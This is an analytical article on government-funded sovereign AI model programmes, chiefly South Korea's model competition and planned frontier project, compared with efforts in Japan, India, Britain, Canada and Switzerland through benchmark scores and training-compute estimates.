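Four teams competed in the second round, which ended in August 2026. The ministry at first kept most of the scores private, then published all of them after Motif asked it to and the other teams agreed, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The second column shows each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

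| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best index score by ten points. It objected that its 16-point index lead over LG had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring, as Lee reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). But a more generous conversion would not have prevented its elimination. If the ministry had given full marks for 63, the score of the world's best model at the time, instead of 100, Motif's index lead over LG would have been worth 6.3 points, and it would still have finished nearly a point behind LG overall.

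Motif fell behind mainly in the user tests. It asked whether the users had known whose model they were trying, since knowing this could have helped household names such as LG and SK Telecom. The ministry replied that it wanted models people could use in practice and that the teams had agreed to the criteria.

The government nevertheless relied on Motif's score when it called South Korea third in the world, a ranking that compares each country's best model (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). Motif 3 itself ranked tenth (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). It scored 47 points, more than any other model from outside the United States and China, but this was about 75% of the top score, far from the 95% target.

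### From a narrowing gap to a widening one

When the ministry announced these results on 18 August, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap with the best models had narrowed. The best Korean model was 16 points behind on the index, down from 19 in the first round. But on 2 October, Ryu said the gap had widened since April, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the August comparison already covered the four months after the preview.

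By December Artificial Analysis had made its index harder, and the Korean models scored much lower. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports 14 points for Upstage's Solar Pro 4, 11 for KT's newest model, 9 for SK Telecom's A.X K2 and 8 for LG's K-EXAONE, compared with 66 for Claude Fable 5.2. Motif's model was not on the list.

A.X K2 had scored 35 in August, which was 56% of the top score at the time, but it now had only 14% of the top score. Most of that fall must come from the new tests. A target of 95% is therefore nearly meaningless unless the government also specifies which tests to use. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only 8 points when the index changed in the autumn, so the easier tests had probably overstated the Korean model's ability more than Kimi's.

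In November, after the second round, LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its earlier model. In LG's own tests, the new model scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, a test of automating office tasks, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The earlier version had scored 16.9, and much of the gain of almost 58 points in eight weeks may come from training on similar tasks. But V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and LG's model was about five points behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in a programming test, according to 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two.

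The public will be able to judge the results from 15 December, when SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch free AI services with state support. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the services had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, according to Infobae's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). An industry source quoted by ITHome wants the government to reveal which foreign services it compared them with and how it arrived at the figure. The rules allow foreign models to handle up to a fifth of the use, so a good service wouldn't prove that the Korean models are good.

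### The frontier project

The government is responding to the wider gap with the separate 4.7-trillion-won project that will use the 10,000 new Nvidia chips. It plans to choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start in March, according to The Standard. The competition will continue, and its last two teams can then join the new project or adapt their models for particular industries.

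The competition divides chips among rivals, while the frontier project will concentrate them. The state will also take equity, so that the public shares in any profits. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

Officials disagree about the project's aim. Ryu told reporters that it would be unrealistic to compete with American companies on equal terms and that Korea could hope to come close to the best Chinese open models. A month later President Lee Jae Myung told parliament that the project aimed at "world-leading performance", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Even Ryu's goal is ambitious, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the harder index in late November, more than three times the best Korean score in December.

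South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That sum is close to the amount the frontier project needs.

Ryu defended the competition by saying that no expert could have predicted a year like 2026. When the competition began, Korea was very short of chips and few of its companies were trying to build their own models. In May and June, the ministry had consulted about ten experts from large AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on a different scale. Some of those companies could receive the money. Bae argues that the country needs both programmes, because many industries want a cheap, fast or specialised model rather than the most capable one.

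Critics think the government should have seen the problem coming. Lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese models were already improving when the competition began and that "what was lacking was our strategy", according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone would use the competition's models once a better Korean model existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also supposed to reach the frontier, as Lee reported in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Choi wants the government to define what the new project should achieve and by when.

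Another lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, demanded records of who had approved the frontier project. Bae said he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some of the minutes were not ready, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*.

The critics are right about the trend, if not about Mythos. The ministry planned to raise its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. At that pace, the number of chips would grow 1.7-fold in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. A team with so few chips could stay at 95% of the frontier as it advanced only if know-how made up the whole difference, and there was reason to doubt that without foreseeing any particular American model.

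### Japan and India

Japan is supporting one group from the start, a SoftBank-led consortium called Noetra. The government will give it up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). Noetra is to build a national model as part of a plan that also includes 10 million AI-equipped robots by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The programme is too new to have produced a model that anyone could test. Later payments depend on progress, but this protects taxpayers only if the government is willing to withhold them.

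India spreads its money much more thinly. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), and the largest part is for computing. By June 2026 its suppliers had made more than 45,000 chips available, and users pay a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, according to Financial Express.

A shortage of developers who need the chips limits India's programme more than the supply of chips does. By the end of July the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours, enough to keep 45,000 chips busy for less than nine days. A report quoted by Financial Express found nearly 80% of the chips unused. India has few start-ups that train their own models, and its large IT companies prefer foreign clouds. The mission has also been slow to spend its budget. Actual, revised and planned spending for the first three years adds up to 18% of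 the five-year total.

The mission has still helped to produce some models. In late 2026 the government presented three. The largest, EKA-1 from the Bengaluru company Socket AI, has 26 billion parameters, was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens and supports more than 100 human and programming languages. The other two, from ZenteiQ, have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and were trained on Google's chips. All three can run on computers with no outside connection, which suits offices that handle confidential data. The government's announcement included no scores showing how well the models work in any of those languages.

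### Britain, Canada and Switzerland

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI unit works more like an investment fund than a project to build a national model. It buys shares in start-ups, speeds up visas for their staff and gives them up to a million chip-hours each on public supercomputers. Its first equity investment went to Callosum, which develops software for combining different kinds of chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Six other start-ups received computer time, and some of them must offer future investments to the unit first.

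One of the six, Cosine, is building Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine intends to train it from scratch on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI and have it ready for use by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu. BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds and other large organisations have agreed to help design the model but have not agreed to buy it. It is meant to run on customers' own computers, for work such as checking suspicious payments or reviewing legal documents.

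The unit also runs the £180 million procurement scheme under which Arondite and Doubleword won the first contracts. Doubleword had already received supercomputer time, and the Cabinet Office credits the company with tripling how efficiently Isambard-AI runs models. This is the clearest technical result of the British programme so far, although the figure comes from the government, which paid for the work.

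Canada backed an existing company, Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for businesses. In December 2024 the Department of Finance announced an investment of up to C$240 million to help Cohere get computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The money does not fund a particular model. OhmyNews reported that in August 2026 all four Korean entries scored higher on the Intelligence Index than the leading models from Canada and Europe. Cohere sells mainly to companies that want to keep their data under their own control, so a general index covers only part of what its customers pay for.

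Swiss public institutions built Apertus on a public supercomputer. It is weak compared with frontier models, but Ticino and AI Singapore have both adapted it. The team has also produced a successor, so the programme has kept together people who know how to train a large model.

### Comparing the compute

The million chip-hours that Britain offers a start-up can be converted into training compute. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the allocation comes to

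1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The computing time Cosine received is less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. At $2 per GPU-hour, it is worth about $2 million. That is enough to train a useful specialised model, but Cosine would need a very unusual gain in efficiency to match the best general-purpose models with it.

For EKA-1, the six-operations rule gives

6 × 26 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

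This assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Socket AI's published figures don't show whether it does, and if only a tenth were active, the total would be a tenth as large. Even the higher figure is about 800,000 chip-hours, which would cost about 53 million rupees at India's subsidised price, or 0.3% of the mission's budget for foundation models.

The Korean teams have not published enough to estimate their training runs in the same way. But 1,000 B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as a chip in the British example, could supply 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months at the same 40% of peak speed. The table compares these figures with V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. Its last two rows show how much computation planned chips could supply in 90 days at a quarter of their peak speed.

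| Programme | What the figure covers | FLOP | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | EKA-1, if all parameters are active | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| Britain | Largest allocation to one start-up | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| Switzerland | Training of the larger Apertus model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 |
| South Korea, competition | One team's chips for six months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| South Korea, frontier project | Planned chips for 90 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
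| Japan | 27,500 planned chips for 90 days | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 280 |

Compute doesn't explain all the results. Apertus took nearly twice as much as V3 but is a much weaker model, perhaps partly because the Swiss team restricted its training data. In Korea, Motif joined the competition last and beat LG by 16 points on the index, though the companies may have owned different numbers of chips. Motif had designed its own architecture, tokenizer and training software.

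A Korean team could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining in less than four months, but it would then have little compute left for experiments. The frontier project would remove that limit and show how much of Korea's gap came from a shortage of chips.

### What the funding achieved

None of these programmes has produced a frontier model. Most were never meant to, but Korea's competition was, and it has so far missed its target.

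The results for languages are mixed. Apertus and EKA-1 support many languages that commercial developers have less reason to serve, but that doesn't guarantee they perform well in them. Korean developers don't lead even in Korean. In a 9,396-question test by Seoul National University, foreign models came first in all seven areas, by 4 points in basic science and by 24 in common sense (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). The SK Telecom and LG models in that test were older than the ones the companies entered in the competition. But K-EXAONE 2.0, a competition entry, also ranked behind DeepSeek and Qwen models on specialist knowledge in Korean in LG's own report, as 이 noted.

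Several programmes have partly met the more modest aim of secure domestic use. Switzerland, India and Korea now have models that an office can run on its own computers, and Korean teams have deployed theirs in defence, manufacturing and government. But a foreign open-weight model could do many of the same jobs.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without public money. The effect of public money is easiest to see with Apertus, because public institutions built it on a public supercomputer and no company was about to build the same thing. Cohere and the British start-ups also have private investors. LG and SK Telecom were building language models before the Korean competition began, and the ministry has no similar group of companies without its chips to compare them with.

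KT, which never got into the competition, offers the closest comparison. Its November model scored 11 on the index in December, higher than SK Telecom's and LG's models and lower than Upstage's. This suggests the public chips made little difference, but KT is a large company with its own money, and its model was several months newer than SK Telecom's. A fairer comparison may be possible after February 2027, when one of the three remaining teams will lose its place. If that team, using its own chips, keeps pace with the two winners, the state's contribution was probably small.
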